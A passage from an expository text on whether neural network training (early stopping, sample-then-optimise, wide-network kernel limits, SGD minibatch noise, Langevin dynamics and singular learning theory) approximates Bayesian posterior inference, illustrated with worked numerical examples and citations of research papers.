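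Removing the KL term may not remove all of a prior's influence. They cite a proof that, in linear regression with more parameters than data points, training ends at the belief closest to the starting one among all those that fit the data perfectly. The starting belief therefore acts partly like a prior, but the final belief has no uncertainty about the training data, even if the data are noisy.

However, noisier training can sometimes improve the Bayesian objective. When Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with IVON and kept the full objective, higher learning rates and smaller batches consistently reached lower values of that objective. They suggest that some earlier failures of Bayesian training methods came from poor choices of learning rate and batch size, not from the objective itself.

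## Wide networks and early stopping

When a model's predictions are linear in its parameters and the loss is squared error, we can calculate exactly how far gradient descent has progressed at any time and compare the result with the Bayesian posterior. Very wide neural networks behave almost like such models, so much of the comparison also applies to them.

### How much of each direction training fits

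In linear regression, we can choose coordinates in which the loss is a separate parabola for each direction in parameter space. Let s be the curvature of the total log loss in one direction. It is high if the inputs vary a lot in that direction, and it equals the precision with which the data determine the coefficient. Gradient flow from zero approaches the best-fitting coefficient at a rate proportional to s, so after training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) it has covered the fraction

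1 − e^(−s × t)

A Bayesian with a normal prior centred at zero, with precision λ in every direction, has a posterior mean that covers the fraction

s ÷ (s + λ)

This posterior mean is also the solution of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the loss. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the two with λ = 1/t:

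| Curvature × training time | Gradient descent | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Stopping early therefore acts much like a prior that favours small coefficients, and a shorter training time corresponds to a stronger prior. Gradient descent covers between 1 and 1.2985 times as much of the distance as the posterior mean.

No other choice of λ makes the columns equal. Setting λ to 0.58/t makes them match in the middle row, but the posterior mean then covers too much in the top row (0.15) and still too little in the bottom row (0.95).

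### The prior that early stopping implies

Ali and colleagues also prove that early-stopped gradient flow is exactly the posterior mean for a different normal prior. Its precision in each direction is

s ÷ (e^(s × t) − 1)

At t = 1, this is 0.95 for a curvature of 0.1, 0.58 for a curvature of 1, and 0.00045 for a curvature of 10. The implied prior is therefore almost flat in the directions where the inputs vary most.

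In regression, a Bayesian may choose a prior after seeing the inputs, because only the targets carry evidence about the coefficients. But the prior implied by early stopping also changes as data arrive. If a second batch of similar data doubles the curvature from 1 to 2, the implied precision at t = 1 falls from 0.58 to 0.31. A Bayesian who updated on the batches in turn would keep the original prior.

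The match also depends on the size of the dataset. Neural networks normally train on the average loss, whose curvature does not grow with the number of examples, so the same training time covers the same fraction of the distance with 100 examples as with 10,000. But a posterior mean that covers 0.50 of the distance with 100 examples covers 0.99 with 10,000.

Recent work extends the link between early stopping and penalties. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) relates early-stopped mirror descent to a Bregman penalty, which for EG is the KL divergence from the starting weights. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a method for recovering such penalties from trained models. In linear regression, the penalty due to early stopping is a matrix that depends on the data and shrinks during training.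 With 1,000 coefficients, this matrix has 500,500 free entries, so a single number like λ can only summarise it.

### Does the difference matter for accuracy?

Ali and colleagues show that, for any inputs and any true coefficients, gradient flow stopped at time t estimates the coefficients with an expected squared error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. If the true coefficients come from a prior with equal variance in every direction, ridge regression with the right λ is the best possible method. Gradient flow stopped at the best time then has at most 1.22 times its error, and in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, this ratio was 1.0036. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that early stopping fully matches the ridge benchmark only in degenerate cases.

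The order can reverse if the true coefficients have a different pattern. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, when the linear model is correct, the prediction error of well-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's, and sometimes far smaller. A possible reason appears in the bottom row of the table, where curvature times training time is 10. There the posterior mean leaves 9% of the coefficient unfitted, while gradient descent leaves 0.005%. The closer fit helps when the target depends mainly on high-curvature directions. In one class of such problems, the worst-case rates imply that 100 times as much data cuts gradient descent's error about 60-fold, but the best ridge regression's only about 40-fold.

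The equal-variance prior describes these problems poorly, and the prior that early stopping implies happens to describe them better. The result therefore doesn't show that gradient descent beats Bayesian inference in general.

### Random starts alone give the wrong spread

So far, training has started from zero and produced one estimate with no measure of uncertainty. In *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams instead start gradient descent from random points and treat the results as samples from a distribution that could approximate a posterior.

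Even with a single coefficient, early stopping can fail to match the posterior mean and variance at the same stopping time. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data have precision 1. The posterior mean is then 0.50 of the way from the prior mean to the best fit, and the posterior variance is 0.50. If we draw starting points from the prior and run gradient flow, the variance across runs is e^(−2t). It reaches 0.50 at t = 0.35, when the average run has covered only 0.29 of the distance. By the time the average reaches 0.50, the variance has fallen to 0.25. With further training, every run converges on the same value.

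### Sample, then optimise

Matthews and colleagues described a way to correct this in 2017 under the name "sample-then-optimise". *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces the method to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. For a linear model with normal noise, it has three steps:

1. Draw starting parameters from the prior.
2. Add fresh random noise to each target, with the same variance as the noise in the data.
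3. Train on the noisy targets until convergence, with a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters.

The earlier example of estimating a mean shows why this works. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the observations are 2, 0, 1 and 1. Let w₀ be the random start and let E be the sum of the four added noise terms. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the noisy targets plus half of (w − w₀)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

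w = (w₀ + 4 + E) ÷ 5 = 0.8 + (w₀ + E) ÷ 5

The average of w over many runs is 0.8. Since w₀ has variance 1 and E has variance 4, the variance of w is (1 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.2. These are exactly the mean and variance of the Bayesian posterior, and w is normal because w₀ and E are.

Both sources of randomness are necessary. Without the noise, the variance would be 0.04, and with a fixed start it would be 0.16. Without the penalty, the result of training would not depend on the start, and it would have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, as in the posterior for a flat prior.

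If the observations have no noise and there are more parameters than data points, the method needs neither added noise nor a penalty. Suppose a and b have independent priors with variance 1, and we learn that a + b = 2. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts, so it ends with

a = 1 + (starting a − starting b) ÷ 2

This has mean 1 and variance 0.5, as the posterior does. Gradient descent corrects the sum and leaves unchanged the difference, which the data do not constrain.

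The samples depend only on where each run ends, so any other optimiser that finds the same minimum would work equally well.

### Sampling from a Gaussian process

The same method can draw functions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel is a function that gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. A linear model with jointly normal coefficients is one example, since each prediction is a weighted sum of the coefficients.

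Standard methods for computing a Gaussian process posterior take time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, uses stochastic gradient descent to draw posterior samples in approximately linear time. Lin finds that the predictions are often accurate well before the optimiser converges, and explains that the samples are close to the true posterior both near the data and far from them.

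We can see the reason by stopping sample-then-optimise early. With prior precision 1 and t = 0.1, the distance that each coefficient has moved from its random start towards the noisy data is:

| Precision of the data | Correct fraction | Fraction when stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.376 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The error is large where the data are moderately informative. Where they are more informative, training has finished, and where they are almost uninformative, the prior draw was already nearly a correct sample.

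A better choice of loss can also speed up convergence. The 2022 paper on linearised Laplace moves all the randomness into the penalty. In the example, we train on the original targets but penalise the distance from w₀ + E. The minimum is the same, but minibatch gradients are less noisy because the penalty does not need minibatch sampling. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the result in closed form, as a prior draw plus a correction, which in the example is 0.8 times the gap between the average noisy target and w₀.

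### Training the last layer of a very wide network

The output of a randomly initialised network is a sum of contributions from many hidden units. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at different inputs approach a joint normal distribution as the layers become wider. In the limit of infinite width, a random network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) consider training only the last layer of such a network by gradient descent on squared error. The earlier layers then supply fixed random features, and the output is linear in the trained parameters. As in the example with a and b, training from a random start until the network fits the data exactly gives one sample from the posterior. The prior is the distribution of functions that randomly initialized networks compute.

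### Training every layer

Training all the layers of an infinitely wide network is also equivalent to training a linear model if the learning rate is small enough. The linear model's features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, computed at the start of training. Each of the network's parameters moves by a vanishingly small amount, but their combined changes alter the output substantially.

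The neural tangent kernel compares these gradients at two inputs by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It describes how strongly a gradient step on one input changes the output at another. With a single training example, the network ends at

final output = initial output + r × (target − initial output on the training example)

where r is the tangent kernel between the new input and the training input, divided by the tangent kernel of the training input with itself.

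Suppose the initial outputs have variance 1 and their correlation between the two inputs is k. The variance of the final output across random starts is then

1 − 2rk + r² = (1 − k²) + (r − k)²

The term 1 − k² is the posterior variance for the random-network prior. The other term is zero only if r = k. In general r and k differ, because the tangent kernel includes the effect of changing the earlier layers.

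For instance, take an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), no bias terms, and two inputs of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees. Then k = 0.609 and r = 0.471. If the target is 1, the outputs at the new input have the following distribution:

| What is trained | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.609 | 0.629 |
| All layers | 0.471 | 0.648 |
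| All layers, with the correction described below | 0.471 | 1.556 |

No other single prior would make the middle row a posterior. To give the right mean for every pair of inputs, the prior's kernel must be a multiple of the tangent kernel. To match the variance as well, that multiple would have to be 0.42 at 60 degrees but 0.47 at 90 degrees. We could construct a suitable prior for each set of training inputs, but it would change with every new example. Lee and colleagues conclude that training all the layers does not in general sample from a posterior. They note a possible exception when the two kernels are proportional, as in a network with no biases whose units pass on their inputs unchanged.

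They tested the theory on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. Throughout training, the mean and variance of the outputs closely matched the theory's predictions for training all layers. The exact Bayesian posterior was similar but visibly different. The linear approximation became more accurate with width but less accurate with more data. It could also fail badly late in training with cross-entropy loss, because some logits keep growing.

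### Making an ensemble Bayesian

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starts. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why the spread of those predictions does not match a Bayesian posterior in the infinite-width limit. Training behaves as if the prior were a Gaussian process with the tangent kernel as its covariance, but the networks' initial functions vary less than that prior requires.

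Their correction adds a random function to each network that stays fixed during training. To build this function, they draw a second set of parameters, set those of the last layer to zero, and multiply the rest by the first network's initial gradients. The function adds exactly the missing variance, which in the example above raises the initial variance from 1 to 2. Training then gives a sample from the posterior for the tangent-kernel prior. If the data are noisy, the method also needs noisy targets and a penalty, as in sample-then-optimise.

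This makes the ensemble Bayesian by changing the prior to suit the training method. The new prior differs from the distribution of functions that ordinary random networks compute. This difference matters for experiments that use Gaussian processes to estimate what random networks do.

In a small regression test with 20 data points and networks 512 units wide, only the corrected ensemble matched the variance of the exact tangent-kernel posterior. He and colleagues also prove that in the linear regime its predictions are at least as conservative as those of an ordinary ensemble. Being more conservative helped when test data differed from training data. On a mixture of handwritten digits and unfamiliar letters, the corrected ensemble's error was over 15% lower among predictions with confidence of at least 0.6, while its error on ordinary digits rose by about 0.2%. On colour photographs, there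 was no clear difference in how well confidence predicted errors. These gains do not show that the tangent kernel is the right prior.

In *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators*, Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2025) use trained networks as posterior samples to choose experiments. In each round, they train a network from a new random start, treat it as a plausible description of a physical system, and run the experiment it predicts will do best. The variation between networks encourages exploration. The method needed fewer experiments than competing methods on several simulated systems. Its guarantee covers cases such as training only the last layer.

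However, their algorithm adds no noise to the targets, and its training loss includes a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero. In a linear model, training to full convergence on this loss would remove the effect of the random initialization. In the example with four observations, every run would end at the posterior mean of 0.8. The variation that drives exploration would have to come from incomplete training or from the network's nonlinearity, so good results do not show that the networks are accurate posterior samples.

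### Networks that learn features

All these results for wide networks assume that the tangent kernel stays nearly constant, so the features hardly change. A network that computes a × b × x shows when this assumption fails. Its tangent kernel is proportional to a² + b². If a and b both start at 10, raising their product by 1 changes the kernel by 1%. If they both start at 0.1, the same change in the product makes the kernel about 100 times as large. As in the squared-weight models, a fixed linear model no longer describes training when the starting scale is small.

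In a network with many features, training also changes the kernel's shape, because useful features grow more than others. The final kernel then depends on the training targets. If we treated it as a prior, we would use the targets twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it.

In their *Lecture notes* on the theory of feature learning, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) describe both kernel limits as "lazy learning". They say that feature learning is central to explaining why real networks perform better than these limits and need fewer examples. However, Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which infinitely wide fully connected networks did as well as finite ones or better, while infinitely wide convolutional networks without pooling did worse than their finite counterparts.

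Helias and colleagues also analyse exact Bayesian inference in networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of examples. In these networks, the features adapt to the targets under the posterior, and a fixed kernel no longer describes either the posterior or the result of gradient descent. The failure of the kernel argument therefore does not show that networks with changing features are less Bayesian.

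## Whether the noise in SGD samples from the posterior

Sample-then-optimise takes its randomness from the starting parameters and from noise added to the targets. Ordinary training has another source of randomness, the minibatch noise in SGD, which keeps the parameters moving if the learning rate is constant. In simple cases, the parameters eventually follow a stationary distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point. If this distribution were the posterior, the final parameters of any long enough run would be a sample from the posterior.

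### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is a noisy version of gradient descent that does sample from the posterior. Let U be the log loss summed over all the training examples, minus the logarithm of the prior, so that the posterior density is proportional to e^(−U). Each step is

new w = old w − ε × (slope of U) + √(2 × T × ε) × z

Here ε is the step size, z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and T is the temperature.

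To see why this works, imagine a very large number of runs, and let p be the density of runs at each value of w. The gradient carries runs downhill, which creates a flow of −(slope of U) × p past each point. The noise spreads runs out from crowded regions, which creates a flow of −T × (slope of p). The density stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere, which happens when

p ∝ e^(−U ÷ T)

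At T = 1 this is the posterior. At any other temperature it is a tempered posterior with learning rate 1/T, so a higher temperature gives a broader distribution.

In the earlier example of estimating a mean from the observations 2, 0, 1 and 1, the slope of U is 5 × (w − 0.8), and the posterior has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. With ε = 0.01, each Langevin step moves w 5% of the way to 0.8 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. The stationary variance is then 0.205. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.267, further from the posterior variance, because the two match exactly only in the limit of small steps.

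With more than one parameter, the noise must be isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and independent between directions. It must also have the same strength at every point.

### The temperature of minibatch noise

SGD has no added noise term, and practitioners don't set the size of its minibatch noise directly. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) derives how the size of that noise depends on the training settings.

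Suppose there are N training examples, the batch size is B, the learning rate is η, and the gradient for one parameter has variance c across examples. SGD follows the average loss, so each step moves the parameter by η ÷ N times the slope of U, and the noise in the step has variance η² × c ÷ B. A Langevin step of the same length has noise variance 2 × T × η ÷ N. The two are equal if

T = η × N × c ÷ (2 × B)

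Smith and Le call η × N ÷ B the noise scale. They state that for the comparison to be exact in the limit of small steps, the gradient covariance must be constant and proportional to the identity matrix, which is the isotropy that Langevin dynamics requires.

Ordinary training does nothing to make this temperature equal to 1. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, T is 25 × c, so it equals 1 only if c happens to be 0.04.

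The formula also shows that, at a fixed learning rate and batch size, SGD's variance doesn't shrink with more data as the posterior variance does. Suppose there are 400 observations in the same proportions as 2, 0, 1 and 1. The posterior variance is then 0.0025, and SGD with single-example batches and a learning rate of 0.01 has the same variance. With 40,000 observations, the posterior variance falls to 0.000025, but SGD's variance stays at 0.0025 because its temperature has risen to 100. Keeping the temperature at 1 would require a learning rate 100 times smaller or batches 100 times larger.

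### Broad and sharp minima

When the loss has several minima, the temperature also affects which of them a sampler visits most. Suppose a sharp minimum has U = 0 and a curvature of 100, and a broad one has U = 1 and a curvature of 1. Each minimum's share of the probability is proportional to e^(−U ÷ T) divided by the square root of its curvature. At T = 0.1 the broad minimum has 0.05% of the probability, because the difference in loss dominates. Its share rises to 79% at T = 1 and 90% at T = 10.

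Smith and Le argue that minibatch noise similarly moves SGD towards broad minima, and that test accuracy should therefore peak at an intermediate noise scale. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With the learning rate fixed, accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as the formula for the noise scale predicts. In further experiments, it also rose in proportion to the size of the training set, once the set exceeded about 20,000 images.

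These results support the noise scale as the quantity that matters, but they don't show that the best temperature is 1 or that SGD's distribution has the shape of the posterior. Unexpectedly, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably when Smith and Le added a penalty on large parameters, which corresponds to a normal prior. Some of the benefit of the noise may therefore have come from making up for a missing penalty.

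### SGD in a quadratic bowl

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculate the full stationary distribution near a single minimum. They make four assumptions:

1. The minibatch noise is normally distributed.
2. Its covariance is constant in the region that SGD visits.
3. The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
4. The loss in that region is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction.

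Under these assumptions, the stationary distribution is normal and centred on the minimum. For one parameter whose average loss has curvature a, its variance is

η × c ÷ (2 × B × a)

The posterior variance is 1 ÷ (N × a), so the two match when η = 2 × B ÷ (N × c). With many parameters, one learning rate usually cannot match every variance. Mandt and colleagues show that the best compromise, measured by the KL divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior, is

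η = 2 × B ÷ (N × average gradient variance per parameter)

For the four observations and a batch size of 1, c is 0.5 and the formula gives a learning rate of 1, which is far too large for the third assumption to hold. At that rate, SGD's variance is 0.53, whereas the posterior variance is 0.2. A learning rate of 0.615 gives the right variance but still the wrong shape, because the observations take only three values and the estimates fall into three separate clusters. With 400 observations, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.01, and the variance is within 1% of the correct value.

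Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on a linear regression that predicts wine quality. The covariance of the parameters that SGD visited closely matched the theoretical value. This is a favourable case, since the loss in linear regression is exactly quadratic.

### Noise that depends on direction

The best learning rate can still give a poor match if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the batch size is 10. The average loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another:

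| | Variance, steep direction | Variance, shallow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| SGD, equally strong noise in both directions | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| SGD, noise variance proportional to curvature | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

In the last row, SGD's distribution is round, while the posterior is elongated. SGD's distribution is nearly twice as wide as the posterior in the steep direction and less than a fifth as wide in the shallow one.

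The last row is the more typical case. If the model is correct and there are many examples, the covariance of the gradients at the best parameters equals the curvature, since both are the Fisher information. The noise is then isotropic only if the curvature is the same in every direction, which is far from true in neural networks.

Mandt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by 2B/N times the inverse of the noise covariance corrects the mismatch completely. In the example, this gives a learning rate of 0.02 in the steep direction and 0.2 in the shallow one. As with the curvature matrix, however, only a diagonal version is practical for a large network.

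Mandt and colleagues find that momentum rescales the whole covariance by the same factor, as a change in the learning rate would, so it does not correct the shape.

Another remedy is to add isotropic noise to the minibatch gradients, which gives stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The minibatch noise remains, so the distribution is too wide at any fixed step size ε. But the variance of the added noise is proportional to ε and that of the minibatch noise to ε², so smaller steps reduce the excess. With the 400 observations and single-example batches, the variance is 40% too high at ε = 0.00001 and 4% too high at ε = 0.000001. Smaller steps also slow the sampling, because the influence of an earlier position takes about 250 steps to fade in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

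### Noise that depends on position

Minibatch noise also changes as the parameters move. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) solve several small models without assuming constant noise. The simplest predicts y as v × x and uses squared error as its loss.

Suppose x has a standard normal distribution, and y equals x plus noise with variance 1, so the best coefficient v is 1. The gradient's variance across examples is three times as large at v = 2 as at v = 1, because a wrong coefficient makes larger errors on examples with large x. The noise therefore grows as v moves away from 1, which gives the stationary distribution heavier tails than the normal posterior. If the learning rate divided by the batch size is 0.1, the density far from 1 falls only as the inverse seventh power of the distance, and if the ratio is 0.5 or more,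 the variance is infinite. At a ratio of 0.01, the distribution is close to normal.

### A distribution infinitely far from the posterior

The difference is more serious if we replace v with a product of two parameters, so that the network predicts a × b × x. Doubling a and halving b leaves every prediction unchanged, so a = 2, b = 0.5 fits the data exactly as well as a = 1, b = 1. But under independent normal priors with variance 1, the posterior density at the first point is about a third of that at the second.

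SGD does distinguish them. Let g be the gradient of the minibatch loss with respect to the product a × b. The gradient for a is then g × b, and the gradient for b is g × a. After a step with learning rate η,

new (a² − b²) = (a − ηgb)² − (b − ηga)² = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²)

Every minibatch with a non-zero gradient shrinks the difference between a² and b², as long as the steps are small. In full-batch gradient descent the shrinking stops at a minimum, but in SGD the minibatch noise keeps it going. Ziyin and colleagues call this the law of balance. In their model, SGD ends with a² = b².

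SGD's parameters therefore end up on two lines in the (a, b) plane. A line has no area, so the posterior gives these lines a probability of zero. Each distribution puts all its probability where the other puts none, so the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions.

An infinite KL divergence may be less serious in practice than it sounds. Adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to SGD's final parameters would make the divergence finite and hardly change the predictions. Parameters with the same product make the same predictions, so a wrong distribution along the valley need not matter to someone who only uses the network's outputs.

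But Ziyin and colleagues also find that the distribution of the product itself can be wrong. With the data above, the best product is 1. If the learning rate divided by the batch size exceeds 1/3, the stationary distribution has all its probability at zero, however many examples there are. In the model with the single coefficient v, the distribution stays centred on 1 at the same settings. This result relies on a continuous approximation to SGD, which is less accurate at high learning rates.

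Many real networks have this symmetry. Multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the output. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units, the weights of its two layers became approximately balanced in size. They suggest that anyone who wants to use SGD for Bayesian inference may first have to remove such symmetries from the loss.

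### Limits that do not commute

It is tempting to treat SGD with a very small learning rate as gradient descent plus a small correction. The law of balance shows that this can fail if training continues for long enough. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.5, so a² − b² is 3.75, and suppose g² is always 1:

| Learning rate | a² − b² after 1,000 steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0 |
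| 0.001 | 3.746 | 0.0002 |

If we let the learning rate go to zero before the number of steps goes to infinity, a² − b² never changes and training ends where gradient descent would. With the limits taken in the other order, a² − b² goes to zero however small the learning rate is. We may therefore learn little about a run of ordinary length from a theorem about the stationary distribution at small learning rates.

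### Too little time to mix

A sampler has mixed when its distribution no longer depends on where it started. In a quadratic bowl, the influence of the starting point fades over about 1 ÷ (learning rate × curvature) steps. With a learning rate of 0.02, this is 50 steps for a curvature of 1 but 50 million for a curvature of 0.000001. Networks have many nearly flat directions, where the final parameters may mostly reflect the random initialisation.

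Moving between minima can take much longer. For Langevin dynamics, the typical time to cross a barrier grows in proportion to e^(barrier height ÷ T). With 50,000 examples, a barrier that raises the average loss by only 0.001 has a height of 50 in U. At T = 1, crossing it takes about 10²² times as long as moving around without a barrier. A real run at this temperature therefore stays near one minimum, even if the posterior is spread over many. Many runs from different starting points would reach more of the minima, but the share of runs ending in each minimum would depend on the starting distribution, not on that minimum's posterior probability.

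Mandt and colleagues also argue that no method of this kind can produce more than one effectively independent sample per pass through the data. Developers of large language models often make only about one pass through much of their training text. They usually lower the learning rate towards zero as well, which lowers the temperature, so the parameters settle near a minimum before they could follow a stationary distribution.

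### Flat minima and the local learning coefficient

Mandt and colleagues' fourth assumption, that curvature is positive in every direction, fails in networks with more parameters than they need. The best parameters in these networks often form a curve or a surface, such as the curve a × b = 1. Such minima are called degenerate because the curvature is zero in some directions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory extends the mathematics of Bayesian inference to such models.

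The theory measures how much of parameter space has a loss close to the minimum. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with the loss a² × b², where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. This loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, so its minima form a cross. For comparison, a² + b² is an ordinary bowl with a single minimum. The area in which the loss is below a given tolerance is:

| Tolerance | Loss a² + b² | Loss a² × b² |
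|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller divides the area by 100 for the bowl but only by about 7 for the cross. In general, the volume near a minimum shrinks roughly as tolerance^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. λ is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the cross, whose area also contains a logarithmic factor. In a model with d parameters, an ordinary minimum has λ = d/2, and degenerate minima have a smaller λ.

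The coefficient matters to a Bayesian because the posterior probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its loss. With N examples, the negative logarithm of that probability is approximately

N × (average loss) + λ × ln N

apart from terms that grow more slowly. Among regions with the same loss, the posterior therefore concentrates on the one with the smallest λ as the data accumulate. Under the theory's assumptions, these parameters also give the best Bayesian predictions on new data.

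### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

The formula also predicts Bayesian transitions, which are abrupt changes in the posterior as the amount of data grows. Suppose one solution has λ = 5 and another has λ = 20, but the first has an average loss 0.02 higher. With 1,000 examples, their scores are 55 and 138, and the first solution has almost all the probability. With 10,000 examples, the scores are 246 and 184, and the second has almost all of it. The change happens at around 6,600 examples.

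Networks can also undergo dynamical transitions, which are abrupt changes during training on a fixed dataset. The formula does not include the number of training steps. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, cites a study of a small network by Chen and colleagues (2023), among others, as growing evidence that stochastic training favours degenerate solutions. In such studies, networks tend to predict new data better when they move to a more degenerate solution with a similar loss. Larsson adds that there was little reason to expect this preference for degenerate solutions in advance, since SGD searches locally and does not compare the volumes of distant regions.

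### Langevin dynamics along a valley

Larsson offers a possible mechanism by studying Langevin dynamics starting at zero loss with a very small learning rate. In this limit, the parameters can move only along the set of zero-loss solutions. For the loss a² × b², suppose they start on the line b = 0. The loss is zero everywhere on this line, so the gradient does not push them in either direction along it.

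But the valley is wider near the origin, because the loss rises as a² × b² on either side of the line. Noise keeps pushing b away from zero, and whenever b is not zero, the gradient pushes a towards zero as well. On average, these pushes pull the parameters towards the origin with strength 1/a, which is ten times as strong at a = 0.1 as at a = 1. In the limit, the parameters reach the origin and stay there. This agrees with the posterior, whose density along the line is also proportional to 1/a, except very close to the origin.

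For the loss a⁴ × b², the line a = 0 has coefficient 1/4 and the line b = 0 has coefficient 1/2. In Larsson's heuristic calculation, the parameters move along the line b = 0 until they reach the line a = 0, and then stay on it. The general theory also shows that, for any smooth loss of a suitable type, the parameters can move from less degenerate sets of solutions to more degenerate ones, but not back.

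Larsson derives these dynamics as a candidate for the limit but does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to them. The theory also assumes that the noise is isotropic and that the loss has no kinks, and the second assumption rules out ReLU networks.

### When the noise vanishes

Minibatch noise behaves differently on degenerate sets. When the network that predicts a × b × x is trained on outcomes unrelated to x, its expected loss is a constant plus a term proportional to a² × b². By the law of balance, SGD also goes to the origin. Every minibatch gradient is zero there, so SGD never moves again, but the posterior from any finite dataset still has some width.

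The vanishing noise can also trap SGD at a solution that the posterior does not favour. Consider a network with one parameter that predicts (w − 1)³ × (w + 1)² × x, again with outcomes unrelated to x. Both w = 1 (λ = 1/6) and w = −1 (λ = 1/4) are best solutions. As N grows, the posterior odds in favour of w = 1 increase without limit as N^(1/12), though slowly, since a million examples multiplies the odds by only about 3.

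At w = −1, a small change in w has no first-order effect on the prediction, so every minibatch gradient is zero there. A run that comes close takes steps proportional to its distance from −1 and is less and less likely to leave. The final distribution therefore depends mostly on where the runs started, no matter how strongly the data come to favour w = 1.

If the factor (w + 1) were not squared, the minimum at w = −1 would be ordinary. The noise there would never stop, and with a large enough learning rate it could eventually carry a run to w = 1, where the run would get stuck. Minibatch noise can thus produce a preference for degenerate solutions that looks Bayesian but arises because the noise is weaker near those solutions, not because of their volume.

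### A tempered posterior limited by what SGD can reach

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, attempt a theory for real networks with degenerate minima. They start by observing that parameters drift more slowly late in training than they would in ordinary random motion. In ordinary random motion, the distance from the start grows as the square root of time (an exponent of 0.5), so 1,000 times as many steps lead about 32 times as far. They measured an exponent of 0.33 for a language model with a million parameters, which would lead about 10 times as far, and 0.004 for an image classifier during fine-tuning, which would lead 1.03 times as far.

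They model this as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through soil. The pores are the regions of low loss, and the local learning coefficient λ describes their volume. A second number, the spectral dimension s, describes how quickly SGD spreads through them. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a local steady state proportional to

e^(−average loss ÷ D), where D = ξ^(2 − 2λ ÷ s)

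and ξ is the length scale over which they average the motion. With a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to e^(−N × average loss), so the steady state is a tempered posterior with learning rate 1 ÷ (N × D). The temperature varies between regions, according to how easily SGD can move through each of them.

The derivation requires large batches, a small learning rate and an approximate steady state. It also uses a single number for the noise, even though the noise differs between directions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify this by proving that the error goes to zero as the learning rate falls. But the noise goes to zero at the same rate, so the error need not become small relative to the noise. The mismatch between steep and shallow directions in the quadratic bowl is an error of this kind, and it remains at any learning rate.

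To test the result, they trained 500 copies of a small network from different random starts to separate two interlocking crescents of points, using 512 examples. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the solutions with its share under an approximate posterior. SGD's solutions concentrated where λ was low, and their cluster shares differed from the posterior's. After they corrected for the tempering, with ξ = 0.5, the two sets of shares nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

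The agreement is weaker evidence than this number suggests. Hennick and De Baerdemacker approximated the posterior with SGLD, which they started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and about 10,000 steps per run, SGLD may not have moved far from those solutions, so the reference posterior was not independent of SGD. They also chose ξ by comparing the theory's predictions with SGD's actual distribution, and D depends on ξ. If λ is twice s, D is 4 when ξ = 0.5 and 16 when ξ = 0.25.

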